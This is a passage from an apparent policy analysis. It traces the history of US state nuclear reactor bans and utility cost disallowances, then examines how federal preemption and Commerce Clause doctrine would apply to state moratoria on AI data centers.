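| A solution for nuclear waste | California, Connecticut, Illinois, Kentucky, Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, New Jersey, Oregon, West Virginia, Wisconsin | Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), Connecticut (2022 and 2025), Illinois (2023 and 2026), New Jersey (2026) |
| A statewide vote | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Oregon | Montana (2021) |
| Approval by the legislature | Hawaii, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Vermont | None |
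| No new reactors | Minnesota, and New York on Long Island only | None |

Some states' waste conditions were much stricter than others. Kentucky required only that the federal government approve a disposal method, while West Virginia required a disposal site that had already operated for two years. Montana required a finding that there was "no reasonable chance" of radioactive material escaping, even through an act of God. That was a radiation safety rule, which states could not impose under *Pacific Gas*, but there was little reason to sue because no utility was trying to build in Montana.

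Voters approved restrictions in Oregon in 1980 and Massachusetts in 1982, but rejected bans in Missouri in 1980 and in Maine in 1980 and 1982, according to Ballotpedia's *Nuclear issues on the ballot*.

### The repeals, and California's study

Efforts to repeal these laws failed in six states in 2009, according to an anti-nuclear group's count in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. In 2016, Wisconsin became the first state to repeal its law. Illinois allowed reactors of up to 300 megawatts in 2023 and lifted the rest of its ban at the start of 2026. New Jersey followed in April. According to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026), a developer there now needs safe waste storage that meets federal rules. The old law required a federally approved disposal method, which did not exist.

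*Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*, by the trade association Nuclear Energy Institute, links the loosening of state bans to rising demand for electricity, partly from AI. It also mentions states' clean energy goals. In New York, however, the chair of the state Senate's energy committee was planning a bill for a two-year moratorium, even though the governor wants five gigawatts of nuclear power, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

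In California, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced AB 2647 in February 2026 to exempt newer reactor designs from the 1976 ban. An amendment in April reduced the bill to a study of whether new reactors could help the state reach its 2045 clean electricity goal. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed that version, which leaves the ban unchanged, by September 30, according to *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (Governor of California, 2026).

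The bill's history shows one clear effect of the ban, on state planning. In the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), Calderon complained that state agencies had left new reactors out of their 2021 scenarios for a clean grid because of the moratorium. The new law lets the agencies study nuclear power while the ban remains. So for decades the ban kept reactors out of the state's plans as well as off its land, which made it harder to estimate what the state gave up by banning them.

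Repealing the bans has not led to many new reactors either. None of the four states that dropped their bans by 2022 has a new commercial reactor in operation. Nine Illinois communities have expressed interest in hosting one, but development "could still be decades away" (Dougherty, 2026, *These 9 Illinois communities say they're interested in new nuclear facilities*). Ralph Cavanagh, an environmental lawyer who helped negotiate an agreement to close California's last nuclear plant, told reporters in March 2026 that no power company in the state had "the slightest interest" in building another (*Insurance Journal*). The state's three big utilities were more guarded, and one said all options should remain open.

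### Why the orders stopped

The early reactor boom depended on electricity demand that grew quickly every year and on fixed prices, which General Electric and Westinghouse began offering in 1963, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017). The fixed prices did not last. After the 1973 oil shock, demand grew much more slowly, interest rates rose, and utilities found that reactors cost several times what they had expected.

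Utilities began cutting back their nuclear plans before most of the state bans passed. In the second half of 1974, two years before California's ban, they deferred about half of their nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The report attributed these decisions to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 and placed no new orders between 1978 and the late 2000s.

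Many of the bans came too late to explain the end of new reactor orders. Oregon adopted its ban in 1980, Massachusetts in 1982, Illinois in 1987 and Minnesota in 1994, when there were no new orders to stop. The bans also did not apply to existing plants, and Illinois still has more reactors than any other state.

Nobody started building a new reactor anywhere in the United States between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Since most states never had a ban, this suggests that bans were not the main cause of the industry's decline. Georgia had no moratorium, for example, but its main utility cancelled two reactors at the Vogtle plant in 1974, and replacements of a newer design started up only in 2023 and 2024. Across the country, utilities have cancelled 172 gigawatts of planned nuclear capacity, more than the 130 gigawatts of all plants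 operating, retired or still planned, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023).

A ban probably helped stop at least one project, a plant called Sundesert that San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build in the California desert. The state's Energy Commission could not make the finding on waste that the 1976 law required, the legislature refused to grant an exemption, and the company gave up in 1978. Cost was another obstacle, because the plant was very expensive for a utility of that size.

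The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* rejects the economic explanation and argues that hostile public policy and the risk of further regulation drove investors away. A trade journal article, *Regulatory ratchet clicks, nukes are abandoned*, supports this in part. It found that new safety rules after Three Mile Island affected 11 planned plants, and that owners still intended to build only five of them. But those rules were federal. The state bans may have made investors more nervous, which is hard to measure, but they look much more like a result of the industry's decline than a cause of it.

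States could also refuse a reactor without a moratorium. Wisconsin had no nuclear moratorium when its regulators rejected a reactor at Tyrone. They did so because demand was growing too slowly and the public opposed it, as Power Magazine recounts.

### Making shareholders pay

A regulated utility pays for a power plant with money from investors and lenders, then earns it back, with a profit, through the rates it charges customers. The utility commission can disallow a cost, which means shareholders bear it instead of customers. One ground for doing so is imprudence, which means managers made a decision that was unreasonable given what they knew at the time.

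State commissions had seldom used this power before reactors ran into trouble. In *Prudent Investment Test*, Burns (1985) counted 42 significant prudence cases between 1974 and 1983, compared with nine in the previous 30 years. The large disallowances came later in the 1980s. Between 1981 and 1991, commissions disallowed roughly $19 billion of power plant investment, most of it in nuclear plants.

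Gulf States Utilities first estimated in 1971 that its River Bend reactor in Louisiana would cost $307 million. Demand on the company's system had been growing about 11% a year for four decades, and three outside studies had favored nuclear power, as the court recounts in *Gulf States Utilities v. PSC*. The plant ultimately cost more than $4 billion, and the state commission refused to let the company recover all of it.

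Some states required more than a prudent decision to build before utilities could charge customers for a plant. Massachusetts regulators announced in 1984 that customers would pay for any plant begun after the announcement only if it turned out to be needed and in use. A Pennsylvania statute barred utilities from charging for plants they never finished, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989).

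In deciding which costs a reactor's owner could recover, Kansas presumed that the owner had been imprudent if the reactor produced more power than the state needed and the federal government had approved no method of nuclear waste disposal. Kansas also presumed imprudence when the NRC fined a plant for a safety violation, and Lovell found a similar rule in Connecticut. These rules let states add to the financial penalty for breaking federal safety rules, even though they could not set safety rules themselves.

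These losses were large for individual companies but only part of the total. Komanoff (1985), an energy consultant and critic of the industry, estimated that the waste on about fifty late reactors might reach $100 billion. If that was even roughly right, customers and bondholders bore much of it.

Most disallowances, like many bans, came after the last reactor orders, so they can't explain why the orders stopped either. Their effect on later investment is less clear. Utilities complained that regulators had waited until the money was spent and then changed the terms. In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) tested this by checking whether other utilities in the same state, which had lost nothing, also cut their investment. They found little evidence of opportunism.

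Rules about when a utility may charge for a plant seem to have mattered more than bans for new projects. Missouri voters rejected a nuclear ban in 1980, but in 1976 they had barred utilities from charging customers for plants still under construction. When an attempt to repeal that rule failed in 2009, the utility that wanted a second reactor shelved its plans. Georgia approved such charges the same year, and the Vogtle reactors went ahead there. South Carolina also allowed the charges, but its utilities abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, so early payment helps a project get started but doesn't guarantee its completion.

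### Shoreham

By the 1980s, states were fighting nuclear power over waste, electricity rates, and emergency planning, according to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022). Their most dramatic success came through emergency planning, at the Shoreham plant on Long Island.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each plant to have an emergency plan covering roughly the surrounding ten miles. These plans usually depended on local police, road crews and schools. In February 1983, Suffolk County, where the Shoreham plant stood, concluded that it could not evacuate people safely from a crowded island and refused to adopt a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

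The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote its own emergency plan, in which its employees would direct traffic. A state court ruled that the company had no authority to do that. Federal courts declined to force the county to cooperate, because Congress had never required local governments to take part in emergency planning. The reactor received permission only for low-power tests.

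The NRC then changed its rules in 1987 so that it could license a plant on the basis of the utility's own emergency plan, assuming that officials would do their best in a real accident whatever they said beforehand. Shoreham got its full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and never operate it commercially. Shoreham had cost over $5 billion, compared with an early estimate of less than $100 million.

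The refusal to take part in emergency planning delayed the Shoreham plant by about six years, but the state's control over electricity rates led to its closure. The utility commission had already disallowed about $1.4 billion of the plant's cost as imprudent, and the company needed rate increases to stay solvent. The state granted them as part of the deal to close the plant, so Long Island's customers paid for most of a plant that never supplied them with useful power.

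Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just over the border in New Hampshire, and failed. In 1986, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to make emergency plans for the nearby Massachusetts towns. The delay contributed to the bankruptcy of Seabrook's main owner, but the NRC licensed the plant under the new rule in 1990, and it still runs. Massachusetts did not regulate the site or the main owner's rates, and New Hampshire's government wanted the plant open.

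### The federal waste law

State pressure may also have influenced Congress. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 set out a process for choosing a permanent disposal site, charged nuclear utilities a fee to pay for it, and required the federal government to begin taking their used fuel by 1998. Several states had already passed laws that made new reactors wait for this kind of solution, and the Senate had those laws in mind when it tried to declare their conditions met.

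States also pressed the issue in court. Minnesota challenged the NRC's practice of letting plants store more used fuel without asking whether a permanent site would ever exist, and in 1979 a federal appeals court told the commission to consider the question. But Congress had many other reasons to act. Used fuel was piling up at the plants, and utilities wanted the government to take it. The bans probably added to the pressure for a law, but Congress would very likely have done something without them.

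The law didn't solve the waste problem. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, Nevada fought it for more than two decades, and Congress stopped funding the project in 2011. Nevada's resistance kept the conditions in other states' laws from ever being met. California's moratorium, which was supposed to last until the federal government solved the waste problem, has been in place for 50 years.

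### Safety, costs and other fuels

States could affect safety more directly by taking part in the NRC's licensing hearings, which federal law allowed. Benson compared reactors and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in state participation was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating license. During the licensing delays of the early 1970s, when the average wait was 46 months, that would be about four more months. He also found that a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month once the plant was running.

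Multiplying the two results gives a three or four percent reduction in incidents for that increase in state participation. This is only a rough guide, because Benson says his data cannot establish cause, and most of the incidents he counted were minor. An earlier study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarizes, suggests how the delays might have helped. Hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections, but licensing still took about 11 months longer when opponents raised doubts about preventing or containing accidents. Cohen thought NRC staff spent most of the extra time working through real safety questions.

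*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that state and local political conditions in the United States were correlated with the cost and construction time of nuclear plants, but not of coal plants. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that reactors give opponents more opportunities to cause delay than coal plants do.

At the time, the usual alternative to a reactor was a coal plant. Wisconsin regulators told the company behind the proposed Tyrone reactor to study a coal plant instead. A Pennsylvania law allowed a nuclear plant only if no comparable coal plant could meet environmental rules or if coal would cost customers more. Coal's share of American electricity rose from about 44% in 1975 to 57% in 1985. Pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so states that rejected reactors without considering what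 would replace them were sometimes choosing a more dangerous fuel. Because the bans stopped few reactors, however, they can account for only a small part of coal's growth.

### What could carry over to data centers

The nuclear bans had little effect largely because demand for reactors had already collapsed. Demand for data centers has not collapsed, so a state that refused one today would probably be stopping a project that a company wanted to build. That demand would also put more pressure on the state to give in, just as states dropped their nuclear bans when they began to want the electricity.

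Some of the financial control that states had over reactors should also work on data centers. Missouri had no ban, but its rule about who pays during construction was enough to discourage a reactor. A state can likewise decide how much of the cost of new power lines and plants to charge the data center that needs them. It can't copy the prudence cases, though, because those worked only on regulated utilities whose income depended on the commission. No commission sets an AI developer's prices, so none can stop the developer from recovering money it wasted on a bad data center through what it charges customers.

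Shoreham would be harder to repeat with a data center. Suffolk County could hold up the reactor's license because federal rules made the plant depend on local emergency planning, and nothing in the federal AI bills of 2026 creates a similar dependence. Long Island Lighting also had billions of dollars in a reactor it could not move, and its customers were all on Long Island. A data center needs local services such as water and power, but computing is much easier to relocate, so a developer facing a long delay can look for another site.

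The possible safety benefit of delay seems least likely to carry over to AI. When a state slowed a reactor license, NRC staff spent much of the extra time reviewing that reactor's safety. If a county spends an extra year reviewing a data center's noise and water use, that gives nobody a reason to examine the AI models that will run there.

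## Would the nuclear reasoning hold under a federal AI law?

Only part of the nuclear reasoning would hold, because the nuclear cases depended on the wording of one statute. California kept its reactor moratorium because the Atomic Energy Act left electricity regulation to the states and distinguished between state laws by their purpose. Courts would start from the wording of the federal AI law, which would be different. Depending on that wording, a state's reasons for pausing data centers could matter more than they did for reactors, or hardly at all.

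### What an AI law would lack

A commercial reactor cannot run without an NRC license, but the main AI bills of 2026 require no license for a model, a developer or a data center. The June discussion draft would require licenses only for auditors, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would license the outside organizations that check developers' safety frameworks, and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods.

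The lack of a federal license helps the states. Vermont lost when it tried to close a nuclear plant that the NRC had just cleared to run for another 20 years, but a state that refused a data center would not be contradicting any such approval. Field preemption is also less likely, because a duty to publish and audit safety plans would leave most AI development without federal rules.

Developers would answer that Congress left those gaps on purpose. When Congress deregulated the airlines, it wanted competition to set fares, so a state fare rule would have defeated that goal even where no federal rule existed. A federal AI law that declared a policy of light regulation would support a similar argument.

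The AI bills also have nothing like section 274(k), the savings clause that gave the Supreme Court its main textual reason to consider why California had acted. Under the FRONTIER Act, preemption would instead depend mostly on what a state law requires developers to do. With a federal law like that, a committee report giving economic reasons for a state law might not help the state much, but the state might not need one.

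The Atomic Energy Act has no clause listing the state laws it displaces, but a federal AI law would almost certainly have one. In *Pacific Gas*, the Court presumed that Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose". In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. Lower courts disagree about how broadly that ruling applies, but a state defending a data center law would probably get less help from the presumption than California did.

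### How far "related to" reaches

The broadest express preemption clauses displace any state law "related to" a subject. The leading case on this wording began in 1987, when an association of state attorneys general issued guidelines for airline advertising under ordinary consumer protection laws. For example, advertisements had to display fare restrictions clearly and include all taxes and surcharges in the price. Texas threatened to sue airlines that did not comply, but the airlines sued first.

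In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the airlines. The Airline Deregulation Act preempted state laws "relating to rates, routes, or services", and Justice Antonin Scalia read this to cover any state enforcement that had "a connection with, or reference to" them. He wrote that if Congress had wanted a narrower clause, it would have forbidden states to "regulate" fares. In the ordinary sense, a law regulates something only if it is directed specifically at that thing.

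Texas argued that the clause preempted only laws specifically about airlines. Scalia called that "an utterly irrational loophole", since a general law can interfere with federal policy as much as one aimed at airlines. The clause preempted the guidelines even if they agreed with federal policy.

He then explained how a rule about advertisements affects fares. Most of the cost of a flight is fixed, so airlines sell some seats at high prices to business travelers and fill the rest with cheap, heavily restricted tickets. If every advertisement must state the restrictions, cheap tickets become harder to sell and fares change. That effect was enough to count as a "significant impact". A developer could argue in a similar way that an electricity rule affects the training of models.

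Scalia wrote that some state laws affect fares in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" to be preempted. He suggested that state laws against gambling and prostitution would still apply to airlines, but he did not say where the line falls between preempted laws and permitted ones.

Congress reused the airline wording for trucking in 1994, and the Supreme Court later applied it to a Maine law meant to keep tobacco from minors. The law required tobacco retailers to use delivery services that checked the recipient's identity and age. It also treated a carrier as knowing that a package contained tobacco if the sender was on a state list. In *Rowe v. New Hampshire Motor Transport Ass'n* (2008), the Court held unanimously that the trucking clause preempted both provisions.

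Maine mainly argued that its law was meant to protect children's health. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that the federal statute contained no exception for public health. He added that a state's economic motives are often hard to tell from its health motives, and that Congress had considered limiting the airline clause to "economic" rules and decided against it. Under this clause, no purpose could save Maine's law, although an economic purpose had saved California's moratorium.

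The state also pointed out that its identity check applied to retailers, not carriers. Breyer conceded that this made the rule less direct, but said carriers would still have had to offer a service that the market had not produced. A state that told electric utilities which AI developers they could serve, and on what safety terms, would face the same objection.

Under Breyer's reasoning, a state's power to refuse a data center does not automatically include the power to regulate AI as a condition of approval. Maine also argued that because it could ban tobacco shipments altogether, it could take the milder step of setting conditions on them, an argument that would tempt a state with power over land and electricity. Breyer assumed that Maine could ban the shipments but rejected the conclusion, because otherwise a state could control carriers' routes and prices for any product it was entitled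 to ban.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but doubted that the drafters of a trucking law had expected it to make tobacco easier for minors to buy. A broad preemption clause can displace state laws that Congress did not have in mind.

### The limits of a broad clause

The Court has also declined to read "related to" as broadly as the words allow. A federal law displaced state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. New York once required hospitals to add surcharges of up to 24% to the bills of patients with commercial insurance, which made that insurance less attractive to employers. In *New York State Conference of Blue Cross & Blue Shield Plans v. Travelers Insurance Co.* (1995), the Court upheld the surcharges because they made some insurance more expensive without dictating what a plan had to choose. It left open whether a surcharge could be so high that it effectively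 dictated the choice. A state that charged data centers more for electricity would rely on this case, and a developer challenging the charge would rely on *Morales*.

Extra words can greatly narrow a clause. Robert Pelkey's landlord had Pelkey's car towed during a snowstorm in 2007, while Pelkey was seriously ill. The towing company later traded the car away, although Pelkey's lawyer had told the company that Pelkey wanted it back. Pelkey sued under New Hampshire law, and the company argued that the trucking clause barred his claims.

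In *Dan's City Used Cars, Inc. v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court unanimously let Pelkey sue. When Congress borrowed the airline wording for trucks, it added the phrase "with respect to the transportation of property", and Pelkey's complaint concerned what the company did after his car had stopped moving. Drafters of an AI law could similarly limit a broad preemption clause to state laws related to AI development "with respect to" the testing of models, so that the clause would not cover most rules about buildings.

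The towing company also argued that the preemption clause had to cover its conduct because none of the statute's exceptions did. Ginsburg, writing for the Court, answered that exceptions do not define the scope of a rule. None of the exceptions in the AI bills mentions data centers, but under *Dan's City*, a county defending a noise limit would need an exception only if the bill's preemption clause covered that limit.

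The reach of a federal AI law can depend heavily on how it defines an AI system. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems, and defined such a system to include any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates even partly by using AI. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*, a partisan analysis, argues that this definition covered data centers because they house AI hardware. It adds that the moratorium's exception for state laws that ease zoning and permitting would make little sense if the moratorium applied only to software. The National Conference of State Legislatures warned Congress in May 2025 that the moratorium would override states' authority over where data centers are built.

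That reading is plausible, but *Morales* weakens it. The House chose the verb that Scalia had described as narrower, and a zoning rule directed at buildings and noise does not obviously regulate the chips inside. If the House had written "related to" and kept the same definition, the states' argument would have been much harder to make. The June 2026 draft was even narrower, covering only laws aimed at model development.

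### Cell towers

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is probably the closest model for a law that lets localities decide on a site but forbids them one reason for refusing it. Cell phone companies needed tens of thousands of antenna sites, and residents often objected that radio emissions would harm their health. Congress left towns in charge of the "placement, construction, and modification" of these facilities, with several limits. A town may not:

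- act "on the basis of the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the facility meets federal emission limits
- prohibit wireless service, or regulate in a way that has the same effect
- discriminate unreasonably among companies that offer equivalent services
- take an unreasonably long time to decide, or refuse a site without written reasons and substantial evidence.

Under this law, as under the Atomic Energy Act, the reason for a decision matters, but courts have more to check. A company can challenge a refusal in court within 30 days, and the judge reviews the town's evidence. Residents who oppose a tower because of radiation usually learn to object to its effect on the view instead.

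Giving a nonsafety reason does not always work. In *AT&T Wireless Services v. City of Carlsbad* (2003), a federal trial court in California held that a city could not rely on falling property values if the cause was buyers' fear of radio emissions. But when New York made a similar argument about the Hudson River in *Holtec*, the judge accepted economic harm caused by public fear as a nonsafety purpose. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled against Loudoun County, Virginia, which had cited radio emissions among its reasons for rejecting an antenna site. The county's other reasons were not enough to uphold its decision, although White had been willing to overlook some safety motives in California's law.

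Section 253 of the same Act bars state and local rules that prohibit telecommunications services. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has suggested using it against state AI laws. In *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the section fits most data centers, because it covers the transmission of unchanged information and data centers usually store or process information. The section is most likely to apply to "carrier hotels", buildings where networks connect to one another.

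### Gas pipes and slaughterhouses

In 2019, Berkeley, California, tried to cut greenhouse gas emissions by using its power over buildings to ban gas piping in most new ones. Federal law sets efficiency standards for appliances and displaces local rules "concerning" the "energy use" of products it covers, such as stoves and furnaces. A restaurant trade group sued. The city answered that its ordinance regulated pipes and did not mention appliances.

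The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, struck down the ordinance in *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023). Judge Patrick Bumatay reasoned that a ban on gas stoves would clearly concern their energy use, and that a stove without a gas pipe uses no gas. The city therefore could not avoid the federal law by "moving up one step in the energy chain". Berkeley later agreed to repeal the ordinance.

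That reasoning could be used against a state that tries to influence AI through electricity, because electricity is an input to computing. But the judges confined the ruling to piping on the customer's property and did not extend it to rules about where a utility delivers gas. Berkeley had also completely barred one use of a building, whereas a data center waiting for a power connection can usually do its work later or somewhere else.

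Other judges have rejected Bumatay's reading. When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Michelle Friedland urged other courts in a dissent not to repeat the panel's mistake. In 2025, Judge Ronnie Abrams, a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed a challenge to a New York City law that keeps most gas appliances out of new buildings by limiting emissions from the fuels burned there. She read "energy use" as a technical measure of how much energy an appliance consumes under federal tests. On that reading, a city may decide which fuels people burn in a building without regulating stove design.

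*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned California's attempt to regulate slaughterhouses partly through a ban on sales. After an undercover video showed workers at a California plant kicking and shocking cows too sick to stand, the state required slaughterhouses to kill such animals immediately and humanely, and forbade them to process the animals or sell the meat. Federal rules let slaughterhouses keep a pig that could not walk alive for inspection, and sometimes slaughter it for meat. A federal meat inspection law also barred states from adding requirements for a slaughterhouse's "premises, facilities and operations".

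California argued that the sales ban regulated commerce, not slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that accepting it would "make a mockery" of the federal preemption clause, because any state could turn a rule about how to slaughter animals into a ban on selling meat from animals slaughtered another way. A state would face the same problem if it allowed power sales only to data centers whose AI models had passed its safety tests.

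Kagan treated state bans on slaughtering horses for food differently because they keep a whole kind of animal out of the slaughterhouse and so do not interfere with what happens inside. Her distinction is close to Blackmun's rule in *Pacific Gas*, under which a state could refuse a reactor but could not tell its operator how to run it safely. It suggests that a state would have a stronger legal case for refusing all large data centers than for accepting only those whose AI models it approves of.

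### The same halt with two sets of reasons

Suppose a state finds that requests for power connections exceed what the grid can supply. It stops approving data centers above 50 megawatts for 12 months, whatever their computers do, and orders a study. Now suppose the state passes the same rule with a preamble that cites the risk of catastrophic harm from AI. The first version is the grid halt, and the second is the AI-risk halt.

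Congress could write a preemption law in at least three ways. A nuclear-style law would reserve AI safety to the federal government and preserve state laws with other purposes. A "related to" clause would displace all state laws related to the development of AI models. A cell-tower-style law would leave data center siting to the states but forbid them to act because of catastrophic AI risk when a developer follows federal rules. It would also keep the Telecommunications Act's other limits.

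| Federal law | Grid halt | AI-risk halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style | Likely survives if the findings are sound | Likely fails |
| "Related to" AI development | Probably survives, with real doubt | Somewhat more likely to fail |
| Cell-tower-style | Could fail as a prohibition | Fails because of its stated reason |

Under the nuclear-style law, the preamble would probably decide the case. A court would accept the grid halt if its findings matched the facts. Vermont's economic reasons failed that test. Figures on the queue for grid connections would be safer evidence than claims about household bills, because industry disputes that data centers raise them. The grid halt should also pass the effects test in *English*, since delaying a building by a year gives a developer no direct reason to test a model differently. The AI-risk halt would fail under White's approach. Blackmun would have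 upheld both halts, because neither regulates how a developer makes a model safe.

The "related to" clause would make the preamble much less important. *Rowe* shows that a state's good purpose does not save its law, so a court would judge both halts by their effect on AI development. A developer would say that training needs large data centers and that a year without new ones means fewer or later models. The state would say that the developer can still train any model it likes, in existing buildings or in another state, so any effect on development is too remote. The state has the better argument if it hosts few data centers. A halt in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, could plausibly affect the whole industry significantly.

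The preamble could still hurt the AI-risk halt under this clause, because its reference to AI gives the developer an argument under the "reference to" part of Scalia's test. That argument is not conclusive, because the Court later held in a case about benefit plans that a law "refers to" such plans only if it acts exclusively on them or depends on their existence. But a state would find it hard to call the law's link to AI development remote when its legislature gave AI development as the reason for passing it.

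The text of a cell-tower-style law would bar the AI-risk halt unless the developers were breaking federal rules. The grid halt would have a permitted reason but could still fail because of its length. In 1996 a federal judge let Medina, Washington, pause new wireless permits for six months because the city was using the time to gather information. But in 2018 the FCC declared that section 253 generally forbids moratoria on telecommunications facilities, including temporary ones, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that position in 2020. A state might therefore lose the power to impose a halt under a cell-tower-style law, even though the law protects local siting.

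The pending AI bills use none of these wordings. Both halts would probably fall outside the FRONTIER Act's clause, just as a noise limit would. The main argument against the AI-risk halt would then be that it obstructs the federal law's purpose. The White House's March 2026 framework would preserve "state zoning authority over AI infrastructure", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*. That wording would help both halts if Congress enacted it.

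The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (2026), a draft House bill from Republican Tom Barrett of Michigan, offers less protection than its title suggests. It would bar the head of a federal agency from overriding state or local authority over where data centers are built on non-federal land, or from making federal funds for data centers conditional on giving up that authority. It would not directly stop a developer from asking a court to find that another federal statute preempts a state's halt on data centers. Even a well-drafted bill would leave such disputes. In *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* (Davidson, 2026), Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, says that Congress "can't think of every possible scenario" and that courts would have to settle some conflicts over data centers and electricity.

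### The constitutional limit that needs no AI law

A developer could challenge either halt even if Congress never preempted anything. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it too heavily. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

Discrimination is the more serious charge. A state that exempted data centers serving its own residents, or those owned by local companies, would probably lose in court. But a halt that applies to everyone is not discriminatory just because the companies it affects come from other states. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations, even though every refiner was from out of state.

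If a state law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, courts apply the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) and uphold the law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona wanted a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that they would carry Arizona's name. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant to comply. The Court ruled that Arizona's interest in its reputation did not justify that burden.

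*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. The state imports almost all its pork, so the ban mainly affects farms elsewhere. All nine justices rejected the claim that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. That helps a state whose data center rules change how a developer operates across the country.

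The justices split on how to apply *Pike*. Three thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. Two of those three and two others thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. These five justices upheld the dismissal. But six justices wanted to keep some balancing of burdens and benefits, so the test survives.

The halt based on grid reliability should pass the balancing test fairly easily. A reliable power supply is a local benefit, the delay lasts a year, and developers can build in other states. WilmerHale considers a challenge plausible, especially in a state that gets much of its electricity from its neighbors, but thinks it would be difficult to prove a heavy burden on interstate commerce and little local benefit. The halt based on AI risk has a weaker claim to local benefits, because a model trained across the border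 would be just as dangerous to the state's residents. But it would probably survive too, since a developer would still have to prove that the burden is clearly excessive.

Congress can remove this limit, but only by clearly authorizing states to burden interstate commerce. New Hampshire once ordered a power company to keep cheap hydroelectricity for customers inside the state, and defended the order with a clause in the Federal Power Act that preserved the state's "lawful authority" over exports of such power. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Court held that the clause only preserved existing state powers and did not authorize a state to reserve electricity for its own residents. An AI law that only preserved state zoning powers would probably leave the dormant Commerce Clause in force too.

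## What can state utility regulators demand of a data center?

A state utility commission can make a data center pay more for electricity, wait longer for it, and accept power cuts in an emergency. Refusing service is much harder, because utilities have a legal duty to serve the customers in their territory. The commission must also stay within the authority that the Federal Power Act of 1935 left to the states. That limit applies even if Congress never preempts state AI laws, and the Energy Department has been trying to tighten it since October 2025.

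### Retail sales and wholesale sales

Congress passed the Act because neither the states nor any federal agency could regulate interstate wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. In 1927 the Supreme Court had ruled that Rhode Island could not raise the price a local company charged a Massachusetts utility for power, because the sale crossed a state line. The Act put such sales under the commission that became FERC. The states kept authority over retail sales, local distribution lines and power plants.

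A data center is normally a retail customer, however much electricity it buys. But a campus of several hundred megawatts draws too much power for local distribution lines, so it usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission network, which FERC regulates. Most of the recent dispute is about that connection.

The Supreme Court explained the limits on federal and state authority in two 2016 cases. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (*EPSA*), FERC had told wholesale market operators to pay electricity users for cutting their consumption at busy times, at the same price that generators received for producing power. Generators sued, arguing that these users buy at retail and that FERC was therefore regulating retail sales.

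FERC won six to two. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the agency may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates, even when the effects reach retail customers. But it may not set the terms of a retail sale, however much that sale affects the wholesale market. In her deliberately far-fetched example, a federal rule making every consumer buy a certain amount of electricity would exceed FERC's power even though it would change wholesale prices.

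In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, Maryland exceeded its authority. It wanted a new gas plant inside the state, so it required its utilities to sign a 20-year contract with a developer. The contract guaranteed the developer a fixed price for the plant's capacity, but only if the plant sold it in the regional wholesale auction. If the auction paid less, the utilities made up the difference and charged their customers for it.

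The Court unanimously struck down the program because it replaced a wholesale price that FERC had approved. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a state may not intrude on federal authority over wholesale rates to achieve its ends, "however legitimate". She left states free to encourage new plants in other ways, such as tax incentives, land grants or building the plants themselves.

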